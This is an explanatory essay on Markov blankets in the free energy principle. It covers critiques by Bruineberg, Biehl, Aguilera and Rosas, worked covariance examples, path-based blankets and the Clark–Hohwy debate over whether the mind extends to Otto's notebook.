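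| | A (children) | Aᵀ (parents) | AᵀA (shared children) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Internal state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The internal state trivially shares a child with itself, so we can ignore that entry. The rest of the last column gives the blanket found earlier: smell, movement and wind. Bruineberg and colleagues write A the other way round, with causes in the rows, so the last term has to be AAᵀ. With their convention, AᵀA would pick out variables that share a *cause* with the internal state and leave out wind.

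The matrix correctly finds the blanket of a given inside, but the inside depends on the scores and on how many particles the investigator chooses to label internal. Scaled so that the top score is 1, the scores are 1 for the internal state, 0.78 for wind, 0.65 for smell, 0.59 for movement and 0.32 for food. If we label one variable internal, we get the internal state, as we would hope, but if we label two, we also get the wind. The blanket is then {smell, movement}, where smell is sensory and movement is active, and food is external. This partition puts the wind inside the animal without breaking any of the rules.

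Five variables are a harsh test for a method meant for dense clusters of particles. But Friston also chose the number eight for the soup, and Bruineberg and colleagues call that choice arbitrary.

### The forces that the matrix left out

Bruineberg and colleagues also object that Friston counted only electrochemical influences when he built A, although the particles push and pull on each other too. They say he gave no justification, but he did argue briefly that a single matrix covers both kinds of influence because both depend on position. That works for most of the particles, but not for the barred third, which have empty columns in A even though they exert the same kind of mechanical force on their neighbours as the other particles do.

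Leaving mechanical forces out of A matters because the scheme needs some influences to be one-way, and the barred particles make this possible. Distance is mutual, so two neighbouring particles influence each other electrochemically unless one of them is barred. An active particle must not respond to any external particle, so it can directly influence an external particle only if that particle is barred. Barred particles still exert mechanical forces, however. If A included those forces, every influence would be mutual, and the soup would lose the direct influence of active particles on external ones, which represents acting on the world.

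The same reasoning explains the layers around the internal particles. Friston reports that no simulation produced a barred internal particle. Any particle that influences an internal one is therefore also its child, and children of internal states are never sensory, so the sensory particles must be co-parents, one layer further out. Friston compares the result to a cell, with active filaments supporting a sensory surface. But the resemblance comes from the recipe, which would put any sensory particles in the outer layer of any cluster like this one.

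### Where do co-parents belong?

In the food example, the co-parent is the wind. Under Friston's 2013 rule, the wind is an active state because no external state influences it, which puts it in the same category as the animal's movements. Friston also counts the internal states and their blanket together as the biological system, so the wind becomes part of the animal.

Other papers state the rule differently. *Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2020) groups co-parents with the active states. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (Allen and Friston, 2018) calls blanket states sensory if external states cause them and active if internal states do. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020) mentions only the absent arrows. Bruineberg and colleagues also quote Demekas, Parr and Friston (2020), who describe sensory states as parents and active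 states as children, without mentioning co-parents. The table applies each rule to the wind, with and without the weather added as its cause.

| Rule | Source | Wind | Wind caused by weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory if an external state influences it, otherwise active | Friston | active | sensory |
| Parents sensory, children and co-parents active | Hipólito and colleagues | active | active |
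| Sensory if caused by external states, active if caused by internal states | Allen and Friston | neither | sensory |
| No arrow from internal to sensory or from external to active | *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* | either | sensory |
| Parents sensory, children active | Demekas and colleagues | neither | neither |

The wind affects the animal in the same way in both columns, yet three of the five rules give a different answer when we add the weather. The rule in the second row still classifies the wind as active, but then an external state influences an active one, which the scheme forbids.

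Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's cortex can both activate motor neurons in the spinal cord. If the command is the internal state, the motor neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer belongs to the blanket. Counting the motor neurons as internal and the leg's movement as active doesn't avoid this, because somebody else could also move the leg, and that person's action would then be a co-parent. However far out we draw the line, some outside cause could produce the same effect as the patient.

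One reply is that "sensory" and "active" aren't meant literally. Hipólito and colleagues call them "simply names for statistical constructs". This makes it less strange to call the wind active, but it gives up much of the proposal's appeal. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that if the labels apply so widely, they may not explain anything particular to cognition. They conclude that identifying an agent's edge requires assumptions that are not in Pearl's definition.

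### From living things to every "thing"

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extended the proposal from organisms to anything we can distinguish from its surroundings. On this account, a thing must have internal states that a blanket separates statistically from everything else in order to exist. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* makes the related claim that blankets are "necessary for life", though it describes part of its argument as speculative.

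The monograph keeps the 2013 definition of sensory and active states and repeats the soup simulation with the same blanket matrix and eight internal particles. It replaces ergodicity with a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the probabilities of the states stay constant, though the system need not be at rest or in equilibrium with its surroundings.

It also introduces a new way to divide a system into things. We start with the most densely coupled state, add the states most closely coupled to it, and find the blanket of this group. The group and its blanket form one "particle". We then repeat the procedure on the remaining states until each belongs to a particle. An influence here is any effect of one state on another's rate of change, so a mechanical push should count as much as an electrochemical signal. In principle, that would answer the complaint about the missing forces. However,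 the investigator still decides how many internal states to look for, and Friston calls the result "one of many possible partitions".

Hipólito and colleagues write the same restrictions as four equations of motion, one for the average rate of change of each group, and apply them to a pair of connected neurons. The internal state is the conductance of the receiving neuron, which measures how easily current crosses its membrane, and the active state is its voltage. The sensory state is the voltage of the sending neuron, and the external state is the sending neuron's conductance. The blanket therefore consists of one voltage from each cell and doesn't match the membrane of either. In their model of a laboratory experiment on a single neuron, the sensory state is the current that the experimenter injects, and the external state is the electrophysiologist.

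Bruineberg and colleagues describe another formulation from 2020, by Friston and others, that moves still further from Pearl's graphs. It limits which states influence which and also places a condition on the curvature of the steady-state probability density. The condition relies on the fact that two variables are conditionally independent given all the others if a smooth density's logarithm has a zero mixed second derivative in those variables everywhere. A blanket of this kind needs both absent influences and conditional independence, which are separate properties of the system.

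## Does a missing direct influence guarantee independence across the blanket?

The interior of a cell and its surroundings may never act on each other directly, because everything has to pass through the membrane. Someone who knows the membrane's present state might still learn more about the interior by looking at the surroundings, in which case the two are not independent given the membrane. Friston's 2013 paper defined the blanket by the missing influences, and later papers defined it by this conditional independence. Friston's 2019 monograph claimed that the missing influences imply the independence, but *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proved that neither property implies the other.

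"No direct influence" means that the arrows Friston's scheme forbids are absent. "Independence at a moment" means that, once the system has reached a steady state, the external and internal states are conditionally independent given the blanket state at the same instant.

### A chain that leaks

Three variables are enough to separate the two properties. An external state drives a blanket state, which drives an internal state:

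rate of change of external = −external + noise
rate of change of blanket = −blanket + external + noise
rate of change of internal = −internal + blanket + noise

Each state decays at rate 1, each coupling has strength 1, and each state receives its own independent noise with a variance of 2 per unit time. The external and internal states do not directly influence each other.

After a while the covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, stop changing. Decay shrinks the covariance of the external and blanket states at rate 2, because both states decay at rate 1. The external state's influence on the blanket adds covariance at a rate equal to the external variance, which is 1. These two effects balance when the covariance is 0.5. The same calculation gives the other entries.

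| | External | Blanket | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blanket | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| Internal | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.875 |

The three states are jointly normal, so they are conditionally independent only if no covariance remains between the external and internal states once the blanket is known. What remains is

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875) / 1.5 ≈ −0.042.

This isn't zero, so the present blanket state does not screen off the inside from the outside.

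The reason is that the internal state is a fading record of the blanket's past states, which its present state doesn't fully determine. The present external state gives further information about them. Suppose the blanket is at its average now but the external state is high. A high external state has probably been pushing the blanket up, so the blanket was probably lower a moment ago, and the internal state is probably still low as a result, which is why the covariance is negative. Given the present blanket state, the present external state has a covariance of −(τ/6)e^(−τ) with the blanket state a time τ earlier. The internal state weights that earlier state by e^(−τ), and integrating over all τ gives −1/24, the −0.042 above.

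The unrolled graph leads to the same conclusion. An earlier external state affects both the present external state and an earlier blanket state, which affects the present internal state. The present blanket state is not on that path, so knowing it does not block the path. The present blanket state is also a common effect of the earlier external and blanket states, so knowing it opens another path between them.

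In this example the leak is only about 0.001 bits, but it grows quickly as the couplings get stronger. If both couplings are 2 instead of 1, the remaining covariance is −0.33 and the leak is about 0.03 bits. If both are 0.1, the covariance is about −0.000006.

### Circulation

Biehl and colleagues gave a counterexample with one variable in each of the four groups of states. Every variable decays at rate 1, every influence that Friston's scheme permits has strength −2/3, and the forbidden influences are absent. The external and internal states still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active states are known. In their converse example, the permitted influences have strength −1/2 and the forbidden ones about −0.08. The external and internal states then act on each other directly, but they are independent at a given moment once the sensory and active states are known, because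 the effects happen to cancel, which is a failure of faithfulness.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, conceded that neither missing influences nor independence generally implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to systems with both properties, and that early formulations had not made this explicit. They also warned against applying the rule of parents, children and co-parents directly to the couplings of a dynamical system. The restricted principle doesn't cover the three-variable chain, so the chain is not a counterexample to it.

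But which systems does it cover? The answer depends on how a system moves in its steady state. Its average motion has two components. One is the drift towards more probable states. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, as water does when it swirls around a basin. In a linear system the relation is

J = (Q − Γ)H,

where J lists the direct influences, Q the circulation and Γ the strength of the noise. H is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and it has a zero wherever two variables are conditionally independent given all the others.

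At equilibrium there is no circulation. If the noise is also independent and equally strong everywhere, H is proportional to J, so a missing influence and a missing dependence always occur together. For example, if every arrow in the chain ran both ways with equal strength, the blanket would be exact. One-way arrows create circulation, which mixes the entries of H. In the chain, the direct influence of the internal state on the external state is zero, but that zero is the sum of three terms: −0.037 from the dependence between the two states, and 0.220 and −0.183 from circulation. If the two circulation terms had cancelled, the blanket would have been exact.

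Friston and colleagues make independence across the blanket exact by excluding circulation between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other. They also require external and active states, and sensory and internal states, to be conditionally independent. Active states can still influence external states, but only indirectly, through the circulation between external and sensory states multiplied by the statistical link between sensory and active states, so a modeller can't choose how strongly the agent acts on the world without adjusting something else to match.

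Some papers on the free energy principle went further and excluded circulation between nearly all the groups. Biehl and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, sensory states cannot directly influence internal states, and active states cannot directly influence external states. The four groups then form a chain, external – sensory – active – internal, which makes it doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" fit. Friston and colleagues regard this as a special case that may be common where forces are short-range, as in the example of a cell.

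### How rare are exact blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems with weak couplings. They chose the simplest systems that can show perception and action, on the grounds that a principle that fails there is unlikely to hold where the dynamics are more entangled. They expanded H in powers of the coupling strengths. At first order the blanket holds. At second order a leak appears, and it is proportional to

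(influence of a blanket state on the outside) × (influence of the same state on the inside),

summed over the blanket states. The formula makes sense, because if a blanket state acts on both sides, both sides retain traces of its past. Friston's scheme permits sensory and active states to act on both.

Some arrangements avoid the second-order leak. One is a simple loop from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external, where no blanket state acts on both sides. If all four influences have strength 0.5 and the decay and noise are the same throughout, the blanket is exact. If the last arrow, the agent's influence on the world, is removed, a covariance of about −0.003 returns. An exact blanket in such a loop thus depends on a balance between the strengths of different arrows, and nothing about being an agent would obviously maintain that balance.

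Aguilera and colleagues found that ruling out circulation is even more demanding. Even with very weak couplings, ruling it out between all the groups requires every influence between groups to be matched by an equal one in the opposite direction. But an organism's exchanges with its surroundings are typically lopsided, as when it takes in food and gives out heat. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the mistaken intuition to Pearl's networks, which have no loops and do not represent time. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the same difficulty in two standard models of nonequilibrium physics.

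Defenders of the principle mostly accept these results for small systems. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and work out the conditions under which it gives one when the steady state is normally distributed. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) defends a weaker, statistical claim based on a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel about large random systems. He defined a "blanket index" that is zero for a strict blanket and grows as the coupling across it becomes denser. As the number of dimensions increases, the probability that the index is zero approaches one. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) calls such weakened blankets "soft" and not completely sealed off from the outside world.

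This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that blankets require fine tuning, but it changes the claim. A result about typical random systems doesn't establish that a particular organism has a blanket, because its couplings evolved and were not drawn at random. Small dependences across the blanket can also add up. If, given the blanket, a thousand external states are independent of one another and each provides 0.001 bits about an internal state, together they provide at least one bit.

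### The squirrel's memory

The leak can also be large in a simple system if the system has a memory. Suppose a squirrel has buried a nut under one of two trees, with equal probability, and now sits still with neither tree in view. Its present sensory and active states are the same whichever tree it chose. But its memory matches the nut's location, so its internal state carries one bit of information about the external state, even given the exact present state of the blanket.

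Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, make this objection in general form and credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing it first. If independence at a moment holds, then

I(internal; external) ≤ I(internal; blanket).

In words, the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the present state of the blanket. That rules out old memories that are neither caused by present sensations nor causes of present actions. Remembering things that are out of sight is a large part of what agents do, so this failure is hard to dismiss as an approximation error, unlike the small covariances in linear examples.

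Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, conclude that there is rarely reason to expect independence given the present sensory and active states, and often reason to expect dependence. They add that, under mild assumptions, independence does hold given the whole history of those states. In the squirrel's case, that history includes the sights and movements of burying the nut, and someone who knows those would learn nothing more about the nut from the squirrel's memory.

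### Why whole histories separate

The argument is easiest when time advances in steps. Suppose the disturbances to the four groups are independent and no forbidden arrow is present. The probability of a complete history is then the probability of the starting states multiplied, for each step, by four factors:

P(next external | external, sensory, active)
P(next sensory | external, sensory, active)
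P(next active | sensory, active, internal)
P(next internal | sensory, active, internal)

The top two factors never mention internal states, and the bottom two never mention external ones. If the external and internal starting states are also independent given the starting blanket, we can collect everything into two products:

P(all histories) = F(external, sensory, active) · G(internal, sensory, active).

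Now fix the histories of the sensory and active states. F then varies only with the external history and G only with the internal one. A joint probability that splits in this way describes independent histories, so

P(external, internal | sensory, active) = P(external | sensory, active) · P(internal | sensory, active),

where each word now stands for a whole history. The argument requires neither a steady state nor any restriction on circulation.

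It does require each blanket variable to be directly influenced by only one side. Sensory states may respond to external states and active states to internal ones, but if one blanket variable responds to both, its factor depends on both and cannot go into either F or G. The next table shows this for three arrangements of the same kind as the chain, with all decay rates and couplings equal to 1 and the same noise as before. The entries are covariances between the present external and internal states.

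| Arrangement | Blanket unknown | Present blanket known | Blanket's whole past also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| external → blanket → internal | 0.25 | −0.042 | 0 |
| external ← blanket → internal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| external → blanket ← internal | 0 | −0.125 | −0.134 |

In the middle row, the blanket acts on both sides. Knowing its present value removes only half of the covariance between them, but knowing its past removes all of it. In the bottom row, the outside and inside are independent, but knowing the blanket's value makes them dependent through explaining away, as with the two coins and the detector. A longer record of the blanket strengthens this dependence slightly.

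The wind in the food example causes the same problem. If we treat it as external, the histories of smell and movement do not separate the animal from its surroundings, so we also have to include the wind's history in the blanket.

### The formulation over paths

Later work on the free energy principle adopted a version of this idea, in which a "path" is the trajectory of a state through time. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) requires internal paths to be conditionally independent of external paths, given blanket paths. Beck and Ramstead also define their blankets over paths. However, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, a 2025 review, still presents the blanket as a relation between states of a system in a steady state.

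*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) derives the independence in continuous time. The probability of a path depends on its "action", which is larger the more the actual rates of change depart from the expected ones:

P(path) ∝ e^(−action).

For a system with steady, independent noise, each variable's term in the action is the sum of its squared departures over time, plus a part that does not matter here. Since the action is a sum of these terms, its exponential is a product. If each variable's term involves only one side of the blanket, the product splits into F and G as before.

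The derivation starts from the condition that the expected rates of change have zero mixed second derivative in external and internal states. This condition is not sufficient by itself. In the bottom row of the last table, the blanket's expected rate is −blanket + external + internal, a plain sum, so its mixed derivative is zero. But squaring the departure from that rate produces a term proportional to external × internal, which cannot be split into separate external and internal terms. The derivation therefore also needs each blanket variable to respond to only one side.

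This requirement is easy to overlook. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) describe a general system whose blanket responds to both external and internal states, and state that this form guarantees a blanket over paths if the noise is independent. The system in the bottom row fits that description but has no blanket over paths. The guarantee does hold for the form they give next, which divides the blanket into sensory and active paths and excludes the arrows that are usually forbidden.

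The original intuition about the membrane is correct when applied to paths, but an investigator then needs a complete record of what has happened at the boundary rather than a snapshot. Andrew Critch avoids this requirement by measuring leakage across a boundary one step ahead at a time.

### Consequences for the claim about inference

Friston wanted the independence so he could describe internal states as encoding the probabilities of external states. Biehl and colleagues showed that the 2013 version of this claim can fail even in systems that have no forbidden influences and whose internal and external states are independent across the blanket at a given moment. There may be no way to assign probabilities to internal states that makes the equations hold as claimed. Where such an assignment exists, its probabilities can differ from the correct ones by any amount. Friston and colleagues replied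 that this gap is unremarkable in itself and reflects the difference between exact and approximate inference.

Newer versions attach the probabilities to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. In the chain, when the blanket state is b, the most likely external state is 0.33b and the most likely internal state is 0.58b. Multiplying the internal value by 0.57 therefore gives the external one, even though the chain has no exact blanket. Aguilera and colleagues point out that such mappings are common in linear systems and don't depend on a blanket. Since the most likely internal state is calculated from the blanket state, it can't contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. Biehl and colleagues ask why we should then attribute the beliefs to the inside at all.

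Aguilera and colleagues also object that the argument confuses the average of a rate with the rate of an average. In the chain, external states that accompany a blanket state b drift at −0.33b on average. The most likely external state, 0.33b, changes only when the blanket does, so it has an expected rate of −0.22b and fluctuates with the blanket's noise. In their simulations with couplings of ±0.1, the two quantities diverged even when the noise was very small. By then, Friston and his co-authors had said that the inference emerges only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any particular organism will do.

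The formulation over paths restores the independence, but now an internal path, rather than an internal state, is supposed to do the encoding. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* links the most likely internal path to probabilities over external paths. It doesn't follow that the present internal state alone encodes the present state of the world.

### Building a blanket out of predictions

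Rosas and colleagues construct a blanket from the past instead of searching for variables that form one. Their method works in discrete time.

1. Choose a division of the system into two parts, X and Y, which one can think of as an agent and its environment.
2. Compare the possible pasts of X. Put two of them in the same group if, whatever the past of Y has been, they give the same probabilities for Y's next state. The group to which X's actual past belongs is the active state.
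3. Do the same in the other direction, grouping the pasts of Y by what they predict about X's next state. The group to which Y's actual past belongs is the sensory state.

The active state is the coarsest summary of X's past that keeps everything useful for predicting Y's next state, given Y's own past. Together with the sensory state, it forms a "causal blanket". If X is an animal that affects its surroundings, Y, only by its latest movement, then all of its pasts that end in the same movement give the same active state, regardless of what the animal remembers. The animal can therefore keep memories that are not part of the blanket.

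Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket, which is unique apart from relabelling. This holds even if the system is not in a steady state and its next state depends on its distant past. But the members of a causal blanket are calculated quantities that may not correspond to any node in a causal graph or any physical part of the animal, so it is not a structural blanket.

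A causal blanket also doesn't guarantee that the two histories are independent. That requires the next states of X and Y to be independent of each other, given both pasts. Suppose a single coin toss at each step sets the next state of both parts. Neither part's past helps to predict the other, so the causal blanket is empty, yet the parts share one bit at every step. Rosas and colleagues use this remainder,

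I(next X; next Y | past of X, past of Y),

to measure how badly a loop of perception and action describes the system. A large remainder may mean only that the measurements are too far apart in time, so that influences pass back and forth between them unseen. It may also mean that the two parts really evolve as one. When the remainder is zero, the trajectories of X and Y are independent given the causal blanket's own trajectory, as in Pearl's definition.

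Rosas and colleagues note that their groups may not be causal if some variables are unobserved. The groups then reflect what predicts what, and not necessarily what would happen under an intervention. They suggest using the remainder to favour some divisions into agent and environment over others, since the existence of a causal blanket can't do so.

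## Which of the many blankets is the agent's, and who decides?

Every variable or group of variables in a causal graph has a blanket. In the 20-variable network of Bruineberg and colleagues, we can pick some but not all of the variables as the inside in 1,048,574 ways. For each choice, the parents, children and co-parents of the inside variables give a correct blanket. Conditional independence across a boundary is therefore not enough to show that the boundary is an agent's.

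Bruineberg and colleagues first label one variable, x₁₀, internal. Its blanket is {x₄, x₅, x₉, x₁₁, x₁₅, x₁₆}. They then label x₉ internal instead, which gives a different blanket. Because blanket membership is mutual and x₉ was in the blanket of x₁₀, x₁₀ is now in the blanket of x₉. The table shows how this change affects four of the variables.

| Variable | When x₁₀ is internal | When x₉ is internal |
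|---|---|---|
| x₁₀ | internal | blanket |
| x₉ | blanket | internal |
| x₄ | blanket | external |
| x₃ | external | blanket |

The network is the same in both columns. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that we can identify a blanket only after deciding what is internal. Two of the 20 variables represent the observations a scientist would make, and neither is among the "sensory" states of x₁₀ or x₉. Friston's labelling therefore puts the data in the external world.

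The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of an inside. Suppose we add the animal's smell receptors to the food example:

food → smell → receptors → internal state → movement ← wind.

The internal state's blanket now contains the receptors instead of smell, and smell has become external, although the animal has not changed. We could also add nerve fibres and synapses, and each addition would move the blanket further in. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson, who argues that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the world next to the retina or fingertip.

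Researchers usually choose among graphs by weighing how well each one fits the data against how complicated it is, so the blanket also depends on the instruments that collect the data. A brain scan that measures activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a graph with one variable for each neuron. A scanner with higher resolution could therefore change where the blanket is drawn, even if the brain stayed the same.

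### Does the mind stop at the senses?

These choices matter in a dispute about where the mind ends. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. Their example was Otto, who has a poor memory and relies on a notebook. They claimed that the notebook's entries can count among his standing beliefs, which are beliefs people hold even when they aren't thinking about them, such as the belief that Missouri is a US state.

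The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue against this view in *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016) and *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017). Clark quotes both papers at length in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. Hohwy holds that the mind begins where receptors deliver sensory input, including input from inside the body, and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement arrive. He treats everything beyond that boundary, including the rest of the body, as a hidden cause that the mind has to infer.

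A mind therefore cannot distinguish two worlds that provide the same sensory input, even if one of them is the work of a deceiving demon. In the food example, an artificial scent affects the internal state in the same way as the smell of real food. Hohwy adds that the agent also manipulates the demon, because when the agent tries to move its arm, the demon has to supply the sensations that a moving arm would produce, or the deception will fail.

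This argument doesn't select a particular boundary, because the same limit applies to whatever lies behind any blanket. To choose one, Hohwy uses the idea of a self-evidencing model. An explanation is self-evidencing if what it explains is also the evidence for it. For example, a galaxy's movement away from us explains the redshift of its light, and the redshift is our evidence of that movement. Hohwy treats an organism as a model of its surroundings, so sensory states that the model makes probable are evidence for the model. By staying alive, the organism keeps producing evidence for itself. Many combinations of objects, such as a person and the gun they use to shoot a tiger, can briefly reduce prediction error. Hohwy thinks the system that reduces it over the long run is most likely the ordinary biological organism.

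Part of this criterion, the definition of surprise, does come from the free energy principle. But each blanket has its own sensory states and therefore its own surprise, and the definition doesn't specify how to compare them or how long "the long run" is. In the original food example, with movement counted as part of the animal, the blanket is {smell, wind} without the nose and {food, wind} with it. Each variable is 1 with probability 1/2, and the two in each blanket are independent, so average surprise is 2 bits either way, and we can't use it to decide whether the nose is part of the animal.

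Hohwy's two descriptions of the boundary also seem to differ, since a whole organism includes muscles and skin, but a boundary at the receptors and the spinal cord leaves most of the body outside. Clark makes the related objection that if the whole organism is the model, saying that the model has an inside means only that a blanket separates the organism from its surroundings, which defenders of the extended mind never denied.

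Clark thinks that organisms have many boundaries and that these change. A body contains cells, organs and colonies of microbes, each with its own blanket. Boundaries can also change within a lifetime, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving. If an agent had to keep one fixed boundary, metamorphosis would look like the caterpillar's end, but it is a normal part of the insect's survival. Clark therefore identifies the agent with a process that builds and rebuilds its boundaries. He expects Hohwy to reply that genes control metamorphosis, whereas a person's partnership with a smartphone is fleeting and arbitrary. Clark answers that learning is also part of our biological inheritance and regularly changes which tools we rely on.

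Appealing to a process explains how an agent can survive a change of boundary, but it doesn't select a boundary at any particular moment. Clark says openly that our explanatory interests do that. After lens replacement surgery, for example, the surgeon may care about the boundary between the artificial lens and the tissue behind it, but almost nobody else will. Clark's criterion therefore comes from outside the formalism.

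An experiment that Clark describes shows why he thinks blankets can't settle the matter. Havas and colleagues (2010) used Botox to stiffen people's faces and asked them to press a button when they had finished reading a sentence. After the treatment, people read emotional sentences more slowly, such as one about a close friend being taken to hospital. Facial movement seems to help people understand such sentences, but it could be part of the thinking or just an input to it. The face is outside a blanket drawn around the brain but inside a larger one. Clark points out that asking which side of the blanket the face is on merely restates the question.

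### Three places for a notebook

Otto's notebook raises the same problem in a form that is easy to draw. Suppose it contains the address of the office where he works:

address → notebook entry → sight of the page → brain state → direction he walks.

The table shows three choices of inside.

| Internal states | Blanket | Where is the notebook entry? |
|---|---|---|
| brain state | sight of the page, direction | outside |
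| brain state, sight of the page | notebook entry, direction | in the blanket |
| brain state, sight of the page, notebook entry | address, direction | inside |

All three blankets are exact. The conditional mutual information between inside and outside is zero in every row, so measuring leakage can't help us choose between them.

One of Hohwy's reasons for leaving the notebook outside is that it doesn't appear to play any part in minimising prediction error. Clark replies that a component can serve a system without doing what the system as a whole does. For example, some birds swallow stones that grind their food and so help keep them alive, although the stones are inert. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they have to interpret afresh each time they recall them. We would presumably count those images as part of the aliens' minds, even though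 they are as inert as writing in a notebook.

Hohwy also finds it unattractive that the mind could both represent an object and contain it. There would then be two overlapping systems, each with evidence for its own existence, and so apparently two agents centred on one organism. Clark replies with the example of spectacles, which help set the limits of what a person can see while worn and become an object to look for when lost. He infers that a single agent can have different boundaries at different times. This is convincing for the spectacles, but less so for the notebook, which someone could represent and rely on at the same moment. In that case, Clark has to accept that both boundaries exist and that our interests decide which one matters.

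Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, try to give the extended mind a principled boundary. They start from the commonsense view that the mind ends at perception and action, which Chalmers had described as the hardest challenge for extended minds. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a blog post about Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's book on extended consciousness, quotes his reason that whatever comes before perception or after action isn't truly mental. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein restate the commonsense view in terms of blankets, using sensory states for perception and active states for action. They conclude that the mind has nested boundaries at several scales, some of which include objects in the environment. They also claim that their criteria don't beg the question of whether minds extend.

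The commonsense view supplies a criterion that the mathematics lacks, but it is hard to see how it could choose between the rows of the table. In every row, something could count as a sensory state (the sight of the page, the notebook entry or the address), and the direction in which Otto walks could count as an active state. To prefer the last row, we need a further reason for treating the entry as part of Otto's mind, such as his relying on it as other people rely on memory. Clark and Chalmers gave that reason in 1998, and their argument doesn't need a blanket. The philosopher Marco Facchin argues that using blankets to decide whether the mind extends is circular. This example supports his claim, because we have to decide whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind before we can draw the blanket.

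### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think disputes like this one persist because "Markov blanket" has come to mean two things. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a model that screens off some variables from the rest, and "Friston blanket" for a boundary that is supposed to exist in the world between an agent and its surroundings.

A Pearl blanket is a tool for whoever is using the model. Suppose a scientist uses the 20-variable network to interpret brain scans. Two variables are measurements, and the other 18, including a cognitive process x₁₀, are hidden. A standard approximate method estimates each hidden variable by averaging over the other 17. For x₁₀, the blanket reduces the number of variables to average over to six, which saves a lot of calculation. It would be odd to conclude from this that the brain has a physical boundary around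 x₁₀. If the scientist later adopts a better model, the blanket may change even if the brain has not. Bruineberg and colleagues call this use of a blanket "inference with a model".

Many neuroscientists suppose that the brain also uses a model to infer what is happening around it. If so, the scientist has a model of the brain's model of the world. Pearl blankets can appear in either model, and in each they help whoever is doing the inference. Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to this use, and regard it as one of the strongest applications of the free energy principle.

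"Inference within a model" is a more ambitious project. It uses a single model of both the agent and its surroundings to explain how the agent comes to infer the states of its surroundings. Friston's simulated soup is an example. No scientist inside the soup uses the blanket to simplify a calculation, so the blanket can explain how an agent arises only if it is a feature of the soup itself.

Bruineberg and colleagues show that writers often move from the modest meaning to the ambitious one without defending the step. Allen and Friston write that a blanket can describe a system's boundary, and on the next page that the system's existence depends on conserving it. Hohwy writes that if the blanket breaks down, the agent disappears. *Multiscale Integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and others, 2019) claims that blankets result from a system's dynamics, so that living systems create their own boundaries,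 but later describes "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens*. If an investigator can place blankets at any scale, from a cell to a species, placing one can't be evidence that the system itself created a boundary there.

Anyone who wants to use blankets to find agents therefore faces a dilemma. They can keep to Pearl blankets, which are useful but do not establish where an agent ends, or they can claim that some blankets are real boundaries, which requires premises that the mathematics does not supply. They would then have to explain why one set of variables is the right one, why certain states are internal, and why those states amount to an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues say that nobody has yet made this argument, though they don't claim that it is impossible. They also mention the more modest option of treating the soup as an idealised demonstration that such boundaries *can* emerge,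 without drawing conclusions about actual organisms.

The condition I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0 describes a probability distribution, which may in turn describe a physical system well or badly. So the argument doesn't show that blankets are never real. A causal graph that correctly predicts the results of interventions has captured something about the world, even though somebody chose its variables. But even an accurate graph has a blanket for every group of its variables, so we could be realists about the whole graph and still not know which blanket belongs to the agent.

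### Does there have to be a single boundary?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Bruineberg and colleagues' article in 2022 with 35 commentaries. Some added mathematical objections, including Virgo, Rosas and Biehl's argument about whole histories and Aguilera and Buckley's about systems out of equilibrium. Others objected to the distinction between the two kinds of blanket, or to what Bruineberg and colleagues inferred from it.

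*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that Bruineberg and colleagues had not gone far enough, because Friston blankets would fail to do what is expected of them even if we accepted them. Bruineberg and colleagues had presented their target as separate from the debate between realists, who hold that the unobservable things in a successful theory exist, and instrumentalists, who treat them as useful tools. The philosopher Danielle Williams argued that it arises directly from that debate. She agreed that the distinction helps to show why some claims about what exists require a theory of how a physical system implements a mathematical structure, but she was less sure that people's various positions would fit neatly under the two headings.

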